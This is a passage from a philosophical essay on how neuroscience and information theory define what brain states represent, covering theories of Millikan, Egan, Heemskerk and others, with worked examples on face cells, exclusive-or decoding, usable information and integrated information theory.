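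Ritchie and colleagues count such results as useful evidence but don't think they establish what a region represents. The information a region carries can correlate with the information the brain uses, even if the brain doesn't use it in that form. In the extreme case, the retina's output contains all the visual information the brain receives, so it predicts a good deal about which faces a monkey will recognise, but later areas have to transform it before it can guide the monkey's response to a particular face. V1 may also predict behaviour because it affects later stages that determine the response, or because those stages send signals back to it. Such signals are interesting whatever V1 represents. When Harrison and Tong decoded a remembered stimulus from V1 long after the stimulus had disappeared, they learned that the brain uses V1 for working memory.

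Ritchie and colleagues want a psychological model that connects the arrangement of the activity patterns with behaviour. In one kind of study, researchers ask people how similar various animals and objects are, then compare the answers with the similarity of the corresponding activity patterns. Sha and colleagues found that the patterns which matched people's judgements lay mainly along a continuum from inanimate to animate. Carlson and Ritchie instead found that people responded faster when the pattern lay far from the classifier's boundary, as expected if the brain decides between two categories in a similar way to the classifier.

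Ritchie and colleagues say that these studies suggest a direction for research rather than prove what the brain represents. That seems right, and the worry about correlation remains. If one region's activity patterns are arranged much like those of the region that drives the response, both will predict reaction times. Finding out which one the brain uses would require changing the activity in one of them and seeing whether the response changes.

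### Building use into content

A similar problem arises in philosophy. If a state represents something only because the system can use it, a theory of content should mention the process that uses it. Ruth Millikan's theory starts with this process, which she calls the consumer of the representation. A representation's content is the condition that must hold for the consumer to perform its etiological function in the way that explains why the consumer evolved. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers dive. Diving helped their ancestors only when there was danger, so the slap means danger. It still means danger even if beavers slap at harmless things most of the time, as long as enough past slaps were accurate.

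Millikan's theory gives the right answer about the marks on the computer's case, because they have no consumer. It also gives information only a small role. The beaver's slap must have coincided with danger often enough to make diving worthwhile, but its meaning doesn't depend on what it correlates with best. Shea's theory gives correlation a larger role, since the correlation has to help explain the system's success. The marks on the case correlate with the object's location, but this doesn't help explain the robot arm's success, because the arm would find the object just as well without them.

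Heemskerk thinks that accounts of this kind are too vague about what counts as using information. They typically require a state to guide behaviour, but many things that correlate with the state could be said to guide behaviour. A toad feeds more successfully if its state correlates with flies, yet it may be able to decode only the presence of small black dots. He would restrict the state's content to what the toad can decode.

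The toad still gets some information about flies, because flies are usually what produces small black dots, and so any process in the toad that responds to dots also carries some information about flies. The toad can't tell flies from other things that produce dots, but that is a fact about how finely it discriminates. Decoding therefore doesn't favour dots over flies unless we add that a state represents what it carries the most information about, and that rule also favoured the pattern on the retina over the face.

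Rosa Cao asks what counts as a receiver of signals in the brain. She argues that a receiver must be able to respond to a signal in more than one way, and must gain something from the world by responding well. Single neurons hardly qualify, because a neuron's circumstances consist largely of the chemicals around it, and it gains nothing from the presence of a face as such. Cao concludes that neurons have little or no access to content about the outside world, however much Shannon information passes between them. On her view, genuine representation of the world requires a receiver more like the whole organism. If she is right, finding a cell that responds to a face-selective neuron's output shows only that the information is available to that cell. We would still have to trace its effect on what the monkey does.

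### Signals built to carry information

Use could also mean that a signal exists in order to be used. Martínez (2025), in *The information-processing perspective on representation*, argues that representations are signals adapted for transmitting information, and that they are built to achieve correlation under difficult conditions. He objects to the picture of a system that comes across a correlation and exploits it, as we exploit the correlation between smoke and fire.

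He describes a cognitive task as turning circumstances C, such as the position and shape of a cup, into behaviour B, such as a movement of the arm. A function d(C,B) scores each combination of circumstances and behaviour, with a low score for a good match. No system can get a low score for long unless its behaviour depends on its circumstances, so the task requires the transmission of information. But the transmission has costs, and Martínez groups what a system has to keep low under three headings:

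- **Distortion** is the failure to send the information that the task requires, as measured by d.
- **Rate** is how much information the system sends or stores in total.
- **Complexity** is how much computation it takes to produce the signals and turn them into behaviour.

Suppose a cup can be in eight equally likely places, four on the left and four on the right, and the task is only to choose which hand to use. A signal that identifies the exact place carries 3 bits, but 1 bit is enough to choose correctly every time. The other 2 bits raise the rate without reducing distortion. If the task is to put the hand on the cup, all 3 bits are needed. An efficient signal carries little information that the system doesn't need, so the gap between carried and used information is small. The neuron that added one spike for a lit lamp was inefficient in this sense if the monkey had no use for information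 about the lamp.

Several solutions are usually efficient, because a system can accept more distortion in return for a lower rate or simpler machinery. Martínez's criterion is whether a state shows adaptations to these trade-offs, such as compression, which removes unnecessary detail, or protection against noise. The computer's metal case shows no such adaptations.

Shea and Martínez seem to disagree about signals that become useful by accident. Suppose activity in a brain area that controls breathing happens to correlate with how far an animal has run, and another area begins to use that activity to estimate distance. On Shea's account, the activity could represent distance as soon as the animal's success depends on the correlation. On Martínez's, we have no evidence that the activity is a representation until something about it has adapted to its new use. Until then, it is more like smoke,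 which carries information about fire but doesn't represent it. Neither verdict seems obviously wrong to me, and the two theories may describe different uses that scientists have for the word "representation".

Efficiency better explains what makes a state a representation, which is the metasemantic question, than what the state is about. As Martínez says, adaptations for transmission are largely independent of what the information concerns. Compression can make a signal look like a representation without showing whether it represents the cup or the light from it.

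### Content that nothing has used yet

Robert Cummins and his colleagues argue against use-based theories of content in *Representation and Unexploited Content* (2006). They hold that a representation can have content before the system is able to exploit it, and that the system can later learn to do so. Suppose an animal uses an inner map of its territory only to get home from two feeding sites, then learns to use the same map to go straight from one site to the other. It is natural to say that the map already represented how the two sites lie in relation to each other, and that this is why the animal could learn the new route from it. If content depended on use, the map would have had no such content before the animal learned the new route.

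A supporter of Millikan could reply that the map-reading process has the general function of finding a route between any two places on the map. The direct route then falls under an existing use of the map, even if the animal has never taken it. This reply works if the animal had a general ability to read the map, but not if it could use the map only to get home.

Another reply is that the map only carried information about the direct route, which is all that learning requires. That explains the successful case, but errors are harder to explain. Suppose the map misplaces one feeding site relative to the other, though the animal still finds its way home from each by following familiar landmarks. The map seems to be wrong before the animal uses it for the direct route. Carried information can't be wrong in this way, so if the map is already wrong, it already has content.

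The argument is most convincing when the information is available but unused, and weaker when no existing process could extract it. If content required only that some process could one day develop to use the information, the marks on the computer's case would have content too, since an engineer could add a detector for them. Cummins and his colleagues can avoid this result because they think a representation such as a map gets its content from a structure that matches what it represents. They distinguish this from indicating something, as a signal does. But on that view, unexploited content gives little support to theories that start from correlation.

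### Egan on choosing contents

The accounts so far assume that brain states have contents for a theory to discover. In *How to Think about Mental Content*, Egan argues that scientists mostly assign contents for convenience. Her main example is a filter in David Marr's theory of vision. It takes the brightness of each point in the retinal image, smooths the image and finds where the brightness changes sharply. Mathematically, it computes the Laplacian of a Gaussian. This mathematical description would still be true if the mechanism were part of a system for hearing, or if light behaved quite differently.

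Egan distinguishes the filter's mathematical content from its cognitive content. The mathematical content consists of the numbers that go in and come out, and it is essential to the mechanism. The cognitive content concerns things in the world, such as changes in light or the edges of objects. Vision scientists add it as part of what Egan calls an intentional gloss on the theory, to show how the filter's computation helps an animal see.

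To show how far convenience can affect the choice, she imagines a visual mechanism whose states covary with the edges of objects. On another planet, where light behaves differently, a physically identical mechanism tracks shadows instead, which helps its owners see. A textbook writer describes the mechanism as representing edges. When the publisher wants an edition for both planets, the writer changes this to "edgedows", a property that covers both edges and shadows. The new edition sells badly because readers on each planet need an appendix to relate edgedows to what they see, though nothing in the mechanism makes "edgedow" a worse choice than "edge".

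The gloss still allows for error. If the mechanism responds to a shadow on Earth in poor light, we say it has mistaken the shadow for an edge. It has computed the same function as always. Its error is that it failed at the task we wanted to explain, which was seeing what is where.

Egan accepts that correlation and use matter. She includes facts about the normal environment in the theory itself, for example, that sharp changes in brightness often coincide with object boundaries. She also holds that a structure has cognitive content only if the device uses it in a way that helps with the task. But she claims that these facts leave too many candidates for the content. A frog's state covaries with flies, food and small dark moving things, and she calls it "something of a fool's errand" to ask which one is correct.

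Heemskerk reconstructs her argument, including its later versions, roughly as follows:

1. Content helps to explain a cognitive ability only if it belongs to the scientific theory itself, as opposed to the gloss.
2. It belongs to the theory only if scientists use it to tell one kind of state from another, and only if a natural relation, not convenience, determines it.
3. Scientists tell states apart by the mathematical functions they compute, and they choose contents partly for convenience.
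4. So content doesn't help to explain the ability.

Heemskerk accepts the first two steps and denies the third. He says a difference in content is explanatory only if it changes how the system performs some task. If an experimenter can decode a content but the brain can't, that content fails the test, because it could change without affecting the system. He therefore restricts content to what the system can both pick up from the world and decode.

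He also thinks Egan demands too much precision. More than one mathematical function can describe the same neuron, yet she doesn't conclude that the mathematics is a mere gloss. Content need only be definite enough for scientists to test. This is a fair point, but it helps only if the candidate contents that remain after testing don't differ in ways that matter to the explanation.

### Chang and Tsao's face cells

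Heemskerk's case study is *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain* (2017), by Le Chang and Doris Tsao. They started with 200 photographs of faces and marked landmarks on each by hand. They then used principal component analysis, a statistical method, to find the combinations of features that varied most from face to face. The first combination for shape included the hairline, the width of the face and the height of the eyes. Chang and Tsao kept 25 dimensions for shape and 25 for appearance, which includes the texture and colour of the skin, so they could describe any face with 50 numbers.

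A program generated new faces by choosing the 50 numbers at random, and the researchers recorded from individual cells in macaques while the animals looked at them. From the average face that made a cell fire, they worked out how strongly each dimension affected it. On average, a cell responded to about six of the 50. Its response followed a weighted sum, or dot product:

response ∝ w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅₀x₅₀

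The x's describe the face and the w's describe the cell. Cells in the middle face patches mostly weighted shape, and cells in the anterior medial patch mostly weighted appearance, though both areas contained some cells of each kind.

A single cell of this sort can't identify a face. If a cell has weights of 2 and 1 for two dimensions, a face with the values 1 and 0 and another with the values 0 and 2 both produce a response of 2. But each further cell with different weights adds another equation. Without noise, 50 cells with suitably different weights would be enough to recover all 50 numbers, and with noise, more cells help. Chang and Tsao used the responses of about 200 cells to reconstruct, with high accuracy, the faces the monkeys had seen. This counts against the idea that each cell stands for a particular individual.

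Heemskerk argues that the study distinguishes two kinds of cell by their content, since one kind encodes shape and the other appearance. The mathematics doesn't distinguish them, because both compute a dot product, and neither does location, because each patch contains both kinds. One could object that cells with different weights compute different functions. He answers that no mathematical principle determines the weights. We know what they are, and why they matter for recognising faces, only because they correspond to features of the faces.

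Egan has a good reply. Dot products with different weights are different functions, just as multiplying by 2 and multiplying by 3 are. The explanation does need to include the correspondence between the weights and the features, but this is a fact about how cells covary with things in the world, and Egan's theory already includes such facts. It isn't clear what calling the features the content of the cells adds.

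Heemskerk also imagines that all faces become flat and each begins to emit a characteristic sound. The cells come to encode sound instead of shape, and later areas can decode it. Either the monkey no longer recognises faces, or it recognises them by a different method. In both cases, he says, a change of content has changed the system. But the inputs to the cells have also changed, and perhaps the wiring that makes them sensitive to sound. In Egan's story about edges and shadows, the mechanism stays the same and only the surroundings differ. Answering her would require a case in which content changes while the mechanism and its inputs stay the same, and the system is still affected.

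The restriction to what the brain can decode is more promising, since it rules out some candidates for reasons other than convenience, but it doesn't rule out all of Egan's. The monkeys were looking at computer-generated pictures, and the 50 numbers describe the shape of a face, the shape in the picture and, indirectly, the pattern on the retina equally well. Any later process that can extract one can extract the others. Heemskerk accepts part of this result. Because Chang and Tsao never define "face" in technical terms, he treats the statement that these cells represent faces as a gloss, and claims only that they represent the technically defined shapes and appearances.

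Chang and Tsao suggest that later brain areas read the cells in the same linear way as they did, but they demonstrated only that experimenters can do it. Their evidence is better than a typical scan and avoids the doubts about voxels, because they recorded from single cells and know which features drive each of them. It doesn't show that any part of the monkey's brain combines the responses of 200 cells to recover 50 numbers, or that the monkey would recognise faces less well if it couldn't. Heemskerk himself says that this hypothesis "requires further testing", so the study shows what his reply to Egan needs but doesn't yet supply it.

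## Constraints on what counts as available information

Whether a monkey's brain recovers 50 numbers from 200 face cells depends on what the cells receiving their output can compute. Mutual information does not account for this, because it measures what an ideal observer could extract. One group of proposals replaces the ideal observer with a more limited one. Other proposals count only information that goes beyond what the senses currently supply, or information that helps the system survive.

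To compare them, suppose two cells, A and B, each fire half the time, independently of each other, and a face is present exactly when only one of them fires (a relation logicians call exclusive-or).

| A | B | Face |
|---|---|---|
| silent | silent | no |
| silent | fires | yes |
| fires | silent | yes |
| fires | fires | no |

Anyone who sees both cells knows whether there is a face, so the pair carries 1 bit about it. Each cell on its own carries 0 bits, because a face is present half of the time whether that cell fires or not.

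Now give the pair to a logistic decoder, a common kind of linear classifier. It adds up weighted inputs and turns the total, z, into a probability:

z = w₀ + w₁A + w₂B

P(face) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here A and B are 1 when the cell fires and 0 when it doesn't. A good decoder would have a high z for the two patterns that go with a face and a low z for the other two. But z sums to 2w₀ + w₁ + w₂ over the two face patterns and also over the other two, so no choice of weights can give the face patterns a higher average z. The decoder does best if it ignores both cells and always answers 0.5, so it gets none of the 1 bit that the pair carries.

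### Decoding in one step

In *Peeling the Onion of Brain Representations*, Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen (2019) call a representation explicit if neurons can decode its content in a single step. The usual test is whether a linear decoder can recover the content. Chang and Tsao's face cells pass this test, whereas the information in A and B is only implicit.

This information can easily be extracted in two steps, however. In the first step, one added cell fires when at least one of A and B does, and another fires only when both do. In the second, a third cell, which the first excites and the second inhibits, fires exactly when there is a face. Similarly, the retina's output helps a monkey to recognise faces only after several stages of processing. Explicitness therefore marks the stage at which information is ready for use, but it would be too strict as a definition of what is available to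 the whole animal.

What a neuron can compute in one step is also an empirical question. If a neuron's branches combined some of its inputs before the signal reached the cell body, one neuron might compute the exclusive-or by itself. The information in A and B would then be explicit after all, even though A and B had not changed.

In *How Informational Teleosemantics Works*, Heemskerk (2024) compares this definition with an older one by the cognitive scientist David Kirsh. Kirsh places information on a continuum from explicit to implicit, according to how much computation it takes to extract. The exclusive-or lies near the explicit end, while an encrypted message lies far towards the implicit end for anyone without the key. Kirsh hopes to measure the computation required with computational complexity theory, which studies how the resources needed to solve a problem grow with its size.

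How explicit a code is depends on which resource we measure. Suppose that a face is present exactly when an odd number of 200 cells fire. Any 199 of the cells carry no information about the face, but a chain of 199 exclusive-or steps decodes the whole set. A system could instead look up the answer in one step, but its table would need an entry for every firing pattern, or about 10⁶⁰ entries. The code is therefore fairly explicit if we count the steps in the chain, but too implicit to use if a system has to store the table.

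Kirsh accepts that the effort depends on the system, including what it has learned and how good its memory is. If a system has no connection or procedure that can reliably use some information, that information isn't available to it at all. This excludes the marks on the computer's metal case. Heemskerk builds his own theory of content on a similar notion of availability.

Both definitions concern what a system could extract. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen warn that people who call a code explicit often tacitly assume that later neurons use it. They think a decoding model should ideally predict later brain activity or behaviour from the code, instead of inferring the stimulus.

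### Decoders with limited powers

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) also start with encrypted messages in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. Intercepted messages have high mutual information with the enemy's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but they are nearly useless to everyone else. Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a set of prediction rules, V, called a predictive family.

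Each rule f in the family takes an observation x and gives a probability to every possible value y. It must also make a prediction, f[∅], when there is no observation. If the rule gave probability p to the value that turns out to be the true one, it pays a cost of log₂(1/p) bits. The cost is 0 for a prediction that was certain and right, 1 bit for a probability of one half and 2 bits for a quarter. The measure compares the lowest average cost with and without the observation:

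H_V(Y|X) = inf over f in V of E[ log₂ (1 / f[x](y)) ]

H_V(Y) = inf over f in V of E[ log₂ (1 / f[∅](y)) ]

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

E is the average over all cases, and "inf" is the lowest value that the rules in V can reach or approach. If V contains every possible rule, I_V is ordinary mutual information. Xu and colleagues require that, for any prediction a rule in V can make, V also contains a rule that makes that prediction whatever the observation. A predictor can then always ignore what it observes, so usable information is never negative.

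Without A and B, the best prediction about the face is a probability of 0.5, which gives a log loss of 1 bit. If a decoder can use any rule, having A and B reduces the loss to 0, so the usable information is 1 bit. A logistic decoder's loss stays at 1 bit even with A and B, so the usable information is 0.

Processing can increase this quantity. Replace A and B with the two added cells, one of which fires for "at least one" and the other for "both". A logistic decoder that gives the first a large positive weight and the second an equally large negative weight can now detect the face almost without error. If t is the step that computes the two new cells from A and B, then

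I_V(t(X)→Y) = 1, but I_V(X→Y) = 0

Processing cannot increase mutual information, because of the data-processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that processing creates no new information but can make existing information more usable. In an example from Xu and colleagues, rules for analysing ordinary language extract almost no information from an encrypted text but a good deal from the same text after decryption.

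Unlike mutual information, usable information has a direction. Some functions are easy to compute but very hard to reverse, so a limited predictor can work out the output from the input but not the input from the output. A theory of content also needs a direction, but this is the wrong one. For example, many websites store a scrambled version of each password that is easy to compute and hard to undo. The password therefore provides much more usable information about the stored version than the stored version does about the password. But if either stands for the other, surely the stored version stands for the password.

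### Who chooses the decoders?

A small change in the family can greatly change the amount of usable information. For example, suppose a cell fires when at least one of A and B does. When it is silent, there is certainly no face. It fires three times in four, and the probability of a face is then 2/3. The remaining uncertainty is 0.75 × 0.918 = 0.689 bits, so the cell extracts 0.311 bits of the original 1 bit.

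| Decoders allowed | Usable information about the face |
|---|---|
| logistic decoders | 0 bits |
| one threshold cell, with the best probability for each of its two responses | 0.311 bits |
| every possible rule | 1 bit |

Researchers often use a logistic decoder as a stand-in for a neuron because both add up weighted inputs. But the decoder's probability must change smoothly with the total, whereas the neuron either fires or doesn't. In this example, that difference determines whether a single neuron can get any information from A and B.

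The threshold cell can also make a prediction worse. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that the single-case version of the measure can be negative. When A and B both fire, the threshold cell also fires, and a predictor that relies on it gives the correct answer, "no face", a probability of only 1/3, compared with 1/2 if it ignores the cell. The value for that case is log₂(0.333/0.5) = −0.585 bits.

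Xu and colleagues consider it an advantage that the researcher has to state which predictors are allowed. If this family of predictors, V, isn't too complex, they can also prove how accurately usable information can be estimated from a limited sample. Mutual information between large sets of variables is known to be hard to estimate from such samples. But a theory of content can't leave the choice of V to the researcher. If changing V changed what a state represents, Egan would have a good case that we assign contents for convenience.

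It is better to let the system itself determine V, through the cells that receive the signals and the operations they can perform. But the measure still assumes the best rule in the family, which a researcher needs many labeled examples to find. A real cell's connections may not follow that rule. For example, a cell that receives input only from A gets none of the information, even though it belongs to the family of threshold cells.

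We could limit V to the rules the brain follows now, or include every rule it might learn. With the broader V, the exclusive-or may be available to a monkey that would need a month of training to respond to it. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) adds that what a learner can use depends on its inductive biases (the kinds of pattern it tends to find first) as well as on how complex its rules can be. The disagreement about the animal's map was similar, because whether the map made the direct route available before the animal learned it depended on the choice of V.

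Even a well-chosen V doesn't solve the problem of near causes, because the threshold cell's response still shares at least as much information with the light as with the face. Limiting the reader reduces how much of the carried information counts, but it gives no reason to prefer the face over the light.

### Decoders with the wrong probabilities

A reader can also fail because it relies on a false model of the code. *Measuring integrated information from the decoding perspective* (Oizumi, Amari and colleagues, 2015) uses a concept from information theory called mismatched decoding. A matched decoder chooses the stimulus that makes the observed response most probable, using the true probability of each response given each stimulus. A mismatched decoder does the same with false probabilities.

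Suppose a reader knows how often A fires when there is a face, and how often B does, but treats the two cells as independent. It calculates

q(A, B | face) = p(A | face) × p(B | face) = ½ × ½ = ¼

for each of the four patterns, and gets ¼ again when there is no face. Since no pattern favours either answer, the reader gets 0 bits.

The logistic decoder also got 0 bits, but for a different reason. Suppose a single cell spikes once for each of A and B that fires. Exactly one spike then means a face, and zero or two spikes mean no face. A reader that ignores relations between cells recovers the full bit, because there is only one cell. A logistic decoder applied to the spike count still gets nothing, because the probability it assigns to a face can only rise or only fall as the count increases. That kind of reader would do better on A and B if it had statistics on how they fire together, but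 the logistic decoder needs a more powerful rule.

Oizumi and colleagues were interested in the relation between a system's present state and its own past. They wanted a practical measure for integrated information theory, or IIT, which explains consciousness by how far the parts of a system constrain one another. They divide a system into parts and compare two decoders that work out its past from its present. The matched decoder recovers the mutual information, I. The mismatched decoder assumes that the present state of each part depends only on that part's own past, and recovers a smaller or equal amount, I\*. The difference,

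Φ\* = I − I\*

is the information lost by ignoring the interactions. It is never negative and never exceeds I, whereas two earlier measures for use with recorded data could break these limits. With an approximation based on normal distributions, researchers can calculate Φ\* for large systems.

Oizumi and colleagues use the mismatched decoder for comparison, and they chose its false assumption to measure integration. Nobody claims that part of the brain uses such a decoder to reconstruct the brain's past. To use mismatched decoding as a constraint on content, we would need evidence that some later area of the brain treats A and B as independent.

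### Information beyond the sensors

A digital camera stores a great deal of information about a scene, but it only copies what strikes its chip. Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012), in *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, exclude such copies by counting only the information that internal states add to the sensors:

R = I(E;M|S)

E is the state of the environment, M the internal state and S the state of the sensors. If the sensors completely determine the internal state, as in the camera, R is zero.

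They tested the measure on simulated agents. A block two or four units wide falls diagonally through a 20-by-20 grid, and the agent moves along the bottom row, where it has to catch the small blocks and avoid the large ones. Its four sensors point upwards, with a gap of two units in the middle, and only three of the eight patterns they can show identify the block. The agent therefore has to combine readings from different moments. A block can start in any of 20 positions, have either size and move in either direction, which gives 80 cases. An agent's fitness is the proportion it gets right.

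Marstaller and colleagues evolved two kinds of controller with 16 nodes each: artificial neural networks and "Markov brains", in which logic gates connect the nodes. They ran evolution 200 times for each kind, with 100 agents in each population and 10,000 generations per run. To calculate R, they described the environment by four facts: whether any sensor was active, which side of the agent the block was on, the block's size and its direction.

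Eighteen of the 200 runs with Markov brains produced an agent that made no mistakes. No run with neural networks did, though the best network got 77 of 80 cases right. Average R rose over the generations in both kinds of agent and reached higher values in the Markov brains. At the end of the runs, Markov brains with a higher R also tended to be fitter, with a rank correlation of 0.55. For neural networks the correlation was −0.10, which could easily be due to chance. In both kinds of agent, the internal states carried more information about the environment two steps earlier than about its present state. Marstaller and colleagues point out that an agent needs at least two steps to tell which way a block is moving.

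R is related to success in the Markov brains, but some neural networks did very well without any such relation. Marstaller and colleagues suspect that these networks form memories less easily. The way they measured R may also have contributed. The hidden nodes have continuous values, which the researchers reduced to one bit each before calculating R. They argue that this introduces no bias, but their argument applies to very fine divisions of the values. Dividing the values into only two groups can lose information and never adds any, so the true R of the neural networks may have been higher.

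In *A Tale of Two Animats*, which describes similar agents, Albantakis (2017) objects that R shows only a correlation. An internal node that stored the block's size without affecting any other node would raise R just as much as a node that guides the agent's movements. She also objects that someone outside the system has to choose which features of the environment go into E. Marstaller and colleagues admit that their four facts reflect what they thought important.

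The measure also excludes ordinary perception. When a face is in plain view, the state of the retina already shows that a face is present, so a face-selective neuron adds little or nothing and R is close to zero. Marstaller and colleagues would accept this, because they follow the philosopher John Haugeland, for whom a representation stands in for something that the senses no longer supply. But it is odd for a measure of representation to exclude the neuron most neuroscientists would mention first. Yet a camera that still holds yesterday's photograph has a positive R, because the photograph carries information about objects that are now out of view and haven't moved.

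Conditioning on the sensors can also add information that the internal state doesn't carry by itself. Suppose A is an internal cell and B is the only sensor. A alone carries no information about whether a face is present, but A and B together determine it, so R is 1 bit. A more natural example is an internal record of where the eyes are pointing. Together with the position of an image on the retina, this record shows where an object is, so R can be high for the object's position, even though we would normally say that the record represents the direction of the eyes.

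### Information that keeps a system going

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, propose that a system's information about its environment is meaningful, or semantic, if the system needs it to go on existing. They want this definition to apply to any physical system, without relying on a goal that a scientist assigns to the system or on a history of natural selection, which an artificial organism may not have.

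They measure how well a system goes on existing by its viability, which they define as the negative of the entropy of its states. A living bird keeps to a narrow range of temperatures, shapes and chemical conditions, while a dead one decays in many different ways. The procedure is then roughly this:

1. Choose a system, an environment, a length of time and the probabilities of their initial states.
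2. Let the system run for that time and measure its viability.
3. Go back to the start, scramble some or all of the correlations between system and environment, and measure the viability again.
4. Among the scrambled versions that lose no viability, find the one that keeps the least information. What it keeps is the system's semantic information.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert describe birds that remember where they have hidden food in a forest. If we moved the birds at random between forests, they would search in the wrong places and more of them would die within a year. Moving rocks between fields would not change how quickly they crumble, so rocks have almost no semantic information.

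Suppose each bird has hidden its food in one of four trees and also remembers whether a woodpecker was calling at the time. The memory carries 2 bits about the tree and 1 bit about the woodpecker. Scrambling the information about the woodpecker does the bird no harm, so only 2 of the 3 bits are semantic. Kolchinsky and Wolpert call this proportion, here two thirds, the semantic efficiency. If the trees stood in two close pairs, and a bird that reached the right pair always found its food, only 1 bit would be semantic. The method therefore removes unrelated facts and needless detail, which mutual information tends to include.

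The content of a state is the probability, after the scrambling, of each condition of the environment given that state. For a bird, this includes how probable each hiding place is given what its brain has stored. Like Skyrms's lists, these probabilities are neither true nor false, so the definition does not count remembering the wrong tree as an error, even though the bird may starve as a result.

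A system can use information that is not semantic. Suppose the bird sings more often if it remembers a woodpecker, and singing has no effect on its survival. The bird uses the memory, because the memory changes its behaviour, but scrambling the memory would not affect its viability. The memory therefore counts as meaningless, although a biologist studying birdsong would want to know what it is about.

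The measure can also show that information is harmful. Kolchinsky and Wolpert imagine a mutant bacterium that senses where food is and swims away from it. Scrambling the correlation between the bacterium's state and the food's location would help the bacterium, so the information has a negative value. All of it can be scrambled without any loss of viability, so by that criterion none of it is semantic information. Yet the bacterium clearly uses the information, which is accurate, and its mistake is to swim the wrong way. A negative value therefore doesn't show that a state misrepresents anything.

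A Pacific salmon is a harder case because it behaves as it should. It finds the river where it hatched partly by smell, swims up it, spawns and dies. A salmon that couldn't find the river might live longer, so by this measure its memory of the smell could have a negative value. A theory based on etiological function avoids this problem, since salmon have this memory because it helped their ancestors reproduce. Kolchinsky and Wolpert allow other definitions of viability, and one could choose a definition that includes offspring, but then a scientist would again be deciding what counts as success for the salmon.

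Their definition of viability has a further gap. A system whose states have high entropy can't be very likely to stay within the few states in which it is alive. But low entropy doesn't mean that a system is likely to stay alive, since a bird frozen in a block of ice also keeps to a narrow range of states.

The results also depend on the first step of the procedure. Kolchinsky and Wolpert say that hurricanes have little semantic information, because a hurricane moved to another warm part of the Caribbean is much the same an hour later. But if we include cold seas and wait several days, scrambling would put some hurricanes over cold water, where they would weaken. They would then seem to need their correlation with warm water just as the birds need theirs with the trees. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest making the choice objective by looking for the system, time and initial probabilities that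 give the most semantic information. For hurricanes, that might favour including cold seas and waiting several days.

### Constraints of a system on itself

Albantakis's objection to R was that it shows correlation without causal influence. IIT has a notion of information that does involve causal influence, called intrinsic information. A mechanism in some state limits what the rest of the system could have been doing a moment ago, and what it could do next. Albantakis writes the two quantities as

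cause information = D( p(past | present state), p(past) )

effect information = D( p(future | present state), p(future) )

where "past" and "future" are states of the system itself, and D is a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. To calculate the first, we don't use the frequencies with which the system's states normally occur. We imagine putting the system into each possible state equally often and seeing what follows, which separates causes from mere correlations.

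Suppose a cell C fires when exactly one of A and B has just fired, and all four patterns of A and B are initially equally probable. If C fires, two patterns remain, and the difference between the initial and resulting distributions is 1 bit. If C instead fired only when both A and B had fired, its firing would leave one pattern, a difference of 2 bits, and its silence would leave three, a difference of 0.415 bits.

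This calculation doesn't involve faces, so the results would be the same if A and B responded to sounds or if an experimenter triggered them with electrodes. Intrinsic information depends on how the parts of a system affect one another, so two systems with the same wiring and the same present state have the same intrinsic information, even if their surroundings differ. Intrinsic information alone therefore can't determine what in the world a state is about. Albantakis gives the example of a neuron that fires whenever a person sees a picture of a certain actress. The neuron receives only electrical signals from other neurons, and nothing in those signals refers to the actress.

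IIT also requires information to be integrated, which means roughly that some of it is lost however we divide the system into parts. Albantakis's agents show that a system can use information about the world without meeting this requirement. In a simplified version of the falling-blocks task, 13 of 50 populations produced agents with perfect scores after 60,000 generations, and six of the 13 had feedback connections. Albantakis compares an agent that has feedback connections with one whose signals run only from the sensors to the motors. The first agent's two hidden nodes form an integrated system. The second agent has no integrated information, yet it catches and avoids the same blocks. Agents did evolve more integrated networks in a harder task that required more memory, so integration may be an efficient way to use information.

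Lopez and Montemayor (2025), in *The Integrated Information Theory needs attention*, object that a theory based on intrinsic information, such as integrated information theory (IIT), can't explain why perception is more informative than dreaming. Seeing a real tiger gives a person detailed information about what is in front of her, but dreaming of one doesn't. IIT measures a system's intrinsic information, and the environment isn't part of that system. If the relevant part of the brain had the same causal structure in both cases, IIT would have to treat the two experiences as equally informative.

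Defenders of IIT can accept this, because they want to explain what an experience is like, and a dream could in principle feel exactly like seeing. The objection is much more serious for anyone who hopes to use intrinsic information in a theory of content, since only the person who sees the tiger is right about what is there. Albantakis expects evolution to make an agent's internal causal structure match the causal structure of its environment, and perhaps content could depend on that match. But the match is a relation between the system and the world, which a measure of the system's effects on itself does not include.

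## The maximal mutual information theory

In his doctoral thesis, Heemskerk combines limits on what a system can read with an older idea, shared by Usher and Eliasmith, that a state is about whatever it depends on most. On his theory, which he calls maxMI, the content of a representation is the external item with which it shares the most mutual information, among those the system can detect and could use. Heemskerk claims that some neuroscientists already rely on such a theory without stating it. If he is right, content in their work is more than the convenient gloss that Egan takes it to be. Heemskerk limits the claim to neural representations of fairly simple things, such as shapes and facial features, and only speculates about concepts.

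Stated more exactly, a representation R has the item E as its content if and only if R shares mutual information with every item in a candidate set that includes E, and shares at least as much with E as with any of the others. Three constraints apply to the comparison:

1. The values of R include only differences that later parts of the system can use.
2. The values of each candidate include only differences that the senses can discriminate.
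3. The candidate set includes only items that could help to explain what the part of the system containing R contributes to some capacity, such as recognising faces. This contribution is the part's causal-role function.

### Eyes, mouths and ears

Heemskerk illustrates the theory with a single neuron that helps people recognise faces. The neuron might represent eye distance, ear distance or mouth width. He gives each feature six possible values, supposes that the neuron is on 10% of the time, and invents the other probabilities. He reports that the neuron shares 1.147 bits of information with eye distance, 0.451 with mouth width and 0.230 with ear distance, and concludes that it represents eye distance.

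The figure for the eyes is impossible. Mutual information can't exceed the entropy of either variable, and a two-state neuron that is on 10% of the time has an entropy of only 0.469 bits. The invented probabilities also conflict with each other. One of the eye distances has a probability of 0.22 and turns the neuron on with a probability of 0.545, so the two would occur together 12% of the time, but the neuron is on only 10% of the time. The mistake doesn't affect the theory, but the example needs different numbers.

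Suppose instead that the eyes are either close together or far apart, that the mouth is either narrow or wide, and that the ears are either close together or far apart. Each possibility has a probability of one half, and the neuron fires half the time. Its firing indicates the larger value of each feature, but with different error rates.

| Feature | Error rate | Information shared with the neuron |
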